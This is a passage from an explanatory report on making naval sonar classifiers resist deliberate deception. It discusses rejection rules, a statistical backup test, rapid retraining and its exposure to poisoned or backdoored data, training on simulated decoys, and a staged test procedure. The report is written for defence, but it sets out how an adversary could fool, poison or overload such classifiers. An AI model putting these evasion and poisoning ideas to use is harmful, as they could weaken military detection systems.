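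The rejection rule takes up operators' time. Even if 1,000 contacts all resembled the training data, a 95% limit would send 50 of them to an operator, twice the 25 alerts in the earlier example. The real number would probably be higher because many ships at sea are new to the classifier. If operators start to dismiss rejected contacts as routine, the rule gives little protection.

Rejection is most useful against accidental shifts, such as a submarine with a new propeller, which might otherwise be labeled "cargo ship". It is weaker against an adversary who knows the rule and searches for a sound that has familiar features but gets the wrong label. A good imitation of a merchant ship would also pass, since it is designed to resemble the training data. An adversary could also try to exhaust the operators by playing a succession of strange sounds.

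### A classical statistical test beside the network

A check that does not rely on a neural network may have different weaknesses. *A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Robust Deep Learning-Based Array Processing* (Wang and Sahay, 2025) combines a network with a generalised likelihood ratio test (GLRT). A GLRT compares how well two explanations fit the data, in this case "only interference and noise" and "a signal as well". The system acts on the network's output immediately while the slower test runs. If the two results disagree, the system adopts the test's result and repeats any later processing.

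For detection, the test uses the covariance matrix, a table showing how strongly the signals at each pair of sensors vary together. The system calculates one matrix for an earlier stretch of data, R_old, and one for the stretch that follows, R_new. It then computes

T = trace(R_old⁻¹ × R_new)

The trace is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. With a single sensor, T is the new power divided by the old. If a signal doubles the power, T rises from 1 to 2. The system reports a signal when T exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that 5% of the recordings with no signal would cause a false alarm.

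A small perturbation can change power by only a limited amount. If an adversary adds a sound with a tenth of the total amplitude in the new stretch, the power changes by a factor between 0.9² = 0.81 and 1.1² = 1.21, so a T of 2 stays between 1.62 and 2.42. Wang and Sahay prove a similar limit for the covariance matrix of a whole array, but a neural network has no such built-in limit.

The researchers tested the system on 30,000 simulated signals received by eight sensors. As the perturbations grew stronger, the network's accuracy fell, while the statistical test stayed accurate. Adversarial training and a program that removed noise before classification helped the network withstand moderate perturbations but not strong ones.

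Wang and Sahay seem to overstate their result when they conclude that an adversary who targets the test with a small perturbation cannot corrupt the final decision. In the single-sensor example, with a threshold of 1.5, a signal with a T of 2 is safe from the perturbation, but one with a T of 1.6 could drop to 1.3 and go unreported. A quiet submarine is likely to produce a borderline signal like this. The attacks in the experiment were calculated against the network, so the results do not show how well the test would perform against an attack designed to defeat the test. Wang and Sahay acknowledge that the test would fail if an adversary changed the noise enough to violate its statistical assumptions.

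The signals were also simulated radio transmissions that started at a definite moment. A submarine approaching over an hour may hardly change the power from one short stretch to the next, so a sonar version would need a different comparison. A 5% false alarm rate would also produce about 50 false alarms among the 995 contacts without a submarine in the earlier example, compared with 20 from the classifier alone.

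A test of this kind can show an operator that something is there and the direction of the sound, but not whether it is a tug or a submarine. It could guard against a missed detection. To guard against misidentification, a navy would need a classical check on the type of vessel, perhaps one that compares tonals with those of known machinery.

### Rapid retraining and the risk of poisoned data

A navy can also accept that an adversary may sometimes fool its classifier, and try to update the classifier quickly afterwards. Lockheed Martin designed SensorMAX for quick updates. At the RIMPAC exercise in July 2026, two MH-60R helicopters dropped sonobuoys, floating packages with hydrophones, and SensorMAX helped the crews identify what they heard. According to Lockheed Martin (2026), a crew can follow up to eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as before.

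When the system picks up a new target, operators on the ground label the sound, retrain the model and send a small update to the aircraft over an encrypted link. The company estimates that each round of retraining takes less than five minutes. In Fabey's *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*, Richard Whitfield, an engineer at the company, says an earlier trial against a standard training target shortened initial detection by seven and a half minutes, compared with the five or so the team had expected. He considers the system ready for operations, but the Navy is not discussing immediate plans.

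These figures are about speed. In its announcement, Lockheed Martin gives no miss or false-alarm rates and does not explain how operators verify a label before retraining.

Fast updates would make an altered signature less dependable, since it might have to fool a model retrained that morning. But the five-minute retraining can start only after someone has noticed the deception, recorded it and identified the source of the sound. As in the example with 1,000 contacts, noticing can take far longer than retraining.

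Retraining on sounds from the sea also gives an adversary a new way to contaminate the training data. Clark thought that this would probably require access to the sonar system's hardware. With SensorMAX's method, an adversary could instead play a sound near the sonobuoys and hope that an operator labels it wrongly. If operators label a decoy as a submarine, the updated classifier may raise more false alarms. If they label a disguised submarine as a merchant ship, the classifier learns the wrong label for that sound.

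Two of the experiments above suggest that a small amount of new data could seriously harm a model, although neither studied poisoning. In *ROSAR*, 15 further rounds of training on just 151 altered but correctly labelled images reduced the share of objects found in ordinary images from 82% to 39%. Xie and colleagues found that near-identical pieces of ship noise bias a network towards those sounds. Removing the most similar pieces raised accuracy on ShipsEar from 77.1% to 80.4% and cut training time from 27.6 to 12.0 minutes. A decoy that plays a steady sound for ten minutes would supply 39 overlapping 30-second pieces, all much alike, so it is sensible to limit how many pieces may come from one encounter.

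A navy can also run every updated model on a fixed set of verified recordings and block the update if misses or false alarms increase. This would catch broad damage like that in *ROSAR*, but not a backdoor, a form of poisoning in which the classifier misses a submarine only when a particular extra sound is present. The check would fail there because the verified recordings would not contain that sound.

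Waiting for another sensor or a sighting to confirm the label would be safer but much slower. A compromise is to run the old and new models side by side and alert the operator if either reports a submarine. A poisoned update could then add false alarms but not remove a detection that the old model still makes. If each model raises a false alarm on 2% of contacts that aren't submarines, the pair would raise 20 to 40 false alarms per 1,000 such contacts, depending on how often both models make the same mistake.

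### Training on simulated decoys

A navy can train its classifier on the decoys it expects to meet. The Star's *China is working on an ultra-fast torpedo powered by AI* (2025), a reprint from the South China Morning Post, describes a Chinese system that does this for torpedoes. The torpedoes travel inside a bubble of vapour to reduce drag, and the bubble's noise drowns out and distorts the echoes from their targets.

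The news report attributes the work to a paper published in the April 2025 issue of *Command Control & Simulation* by a team led by Wu Yajun and Liu Liwen, from the Chinese navy's armament department and China State Shipbuilding Corporation. The original is almost certainly *Research on an underwater high-speed vehicle target recognition method based on deep learning*, which a library catalogue lists under the same two names and month. The catalogue places it beside *Research on Underwater Echo Generation Method Based on Small Sample*, another paper that uses artificial echoes because real ones are scarce.

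The team first simulated decoys with physical models of bubbles and turbulence, using data from a torpedo test range. They then produced many more examples with a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates decoy signals, another is trained to distinguish them from the originals, and each improves in response to the other. The team trained a separate recogniser on the results. According to The Star, it distinguished submarines from decoys with an average success rate of 92.2%, and its success rate on the most sophisticated decoys rose from 61.3% to more than 80%.

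The system improved substantially on difficult decoys, but close to one in five may still fool it. The average depends on how many easy decoys the test included, and it does not show whether the system mistook submarines for decoys or decoys for submarines. The simulation and the test both used range data, so the result may not hold for decoys or waters unlike those at the range. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks that produce training data, neither of which searches for sounds that would fool the finished recogniser.

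In *Data augmentation based on highlight image models of underwater maneuvering target*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a network entirely on simulated active-sonar echoes from an underwater vehicle and four types of decoy, then tested it on measured echoes. It recognised 112 of the 120 vehicle echoes and mistook the other eight for decoys. It mistook only three of the 530 decoy echoes for the vehicle. A network trained on simulated echoes can evidently classify real ones, at least when the decoys are of the types that the researchers simulated.

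Both systems classify echoes, so their success rates are little evidence of how well a passive classifier would resist a false signature. Training on simulated signatures could still help a passive classifier, but it too would prepare the network only for deceptions somebody has thought of.

### A test procedure for a repaired classifier

An assessor should run the same tests on the classifier before and after the repair. The tests below start with the cheapest, so that a poor repair fails before anyone pays for a ship.

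1. Measure errors on new vessels. No vessel should appear in both the training and test data, as in UniqueShip, and the test set should include recordings of submarines. The assessor should repeat the measurement with several divisions of the data.

2. Test natural changes separately. Different speeds, distances, sea states and hydrophones each need their own test set. *ROSAR* did this for weather, with separate images from calm, windy and stormy surveys. A repair that helps against chosen perturbations may make the classifier worse in a storm.

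3. Attack the complete system with full knowledge of the repair. If the system averages over noisy copies, the attack has to target the average. If it rejects unfamiliar sounds or uses a backup test, the attack has to get past those as well. The assessor should also try perturbations built on other models. If these do more damage than the attack with full knowledge, that attack was badly set up, and its failure proves nothing. Random changes of the same size show how much of the damage comes from the choice of direction.

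4. Simulate sound travelling through water. The attack should now choose a sound at its source, and the simulation should include the surface, the seabed, several hydrophones and noise the adversary cannot predict. Yao, Chen and colleagues, in *A data augmentation method for underwater acoustic target recognition*, combine physical models with recorded data to simulate both the source and the path through the water. They do this to create training examples, but similar simulations could supply tests. The assessor should state the strength of the added sound in decibels relative to the vessel's own.

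5. Test at sea with a cooperating vessel. The crew should switch the added sound on and off in random order, so that changes in the weather affect both conditions equally, and the sonar operators should not know which is which. Some passes should use simpler methods, such as slowing down, for comparison. Trials are expensive and therefore small. If a classifier detects the submarine on all of 30 passes, the true rate of misses could still be as high as about 10%.

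6. Report false alarms beside misses at every stage. A classifier that labels every sound "submarine" never misses one, and a repair can reduce misses simply by moving a little in that direction.

The results should also show whether the repair is worth its cost on ordinary days. Suppose, with invented figures, that the original classifier misses 5% of submarines without an attack and 60% under attack, while the repaired one misses 15% and 30%. If an adversary alters the signature in a share q of encounters, the overall rates of misses, in per cent, are

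Original: 5 × (1 − q) + 60 × q = 5 + 55q

Repaired: 15 × (1 − q) + 30 × q = 15 + 15q

The original and repaired classifiers miss the same number of submarines overall when q is 0.25. If fewer than a quarter of submarines use the deception, the repaired classifier misses more. If the repair also raises false alarms from 20 to 60 per 1,000 contacts, operators have to investigate 40 more contacts per 1,000, even when no one is trying to deceive them.
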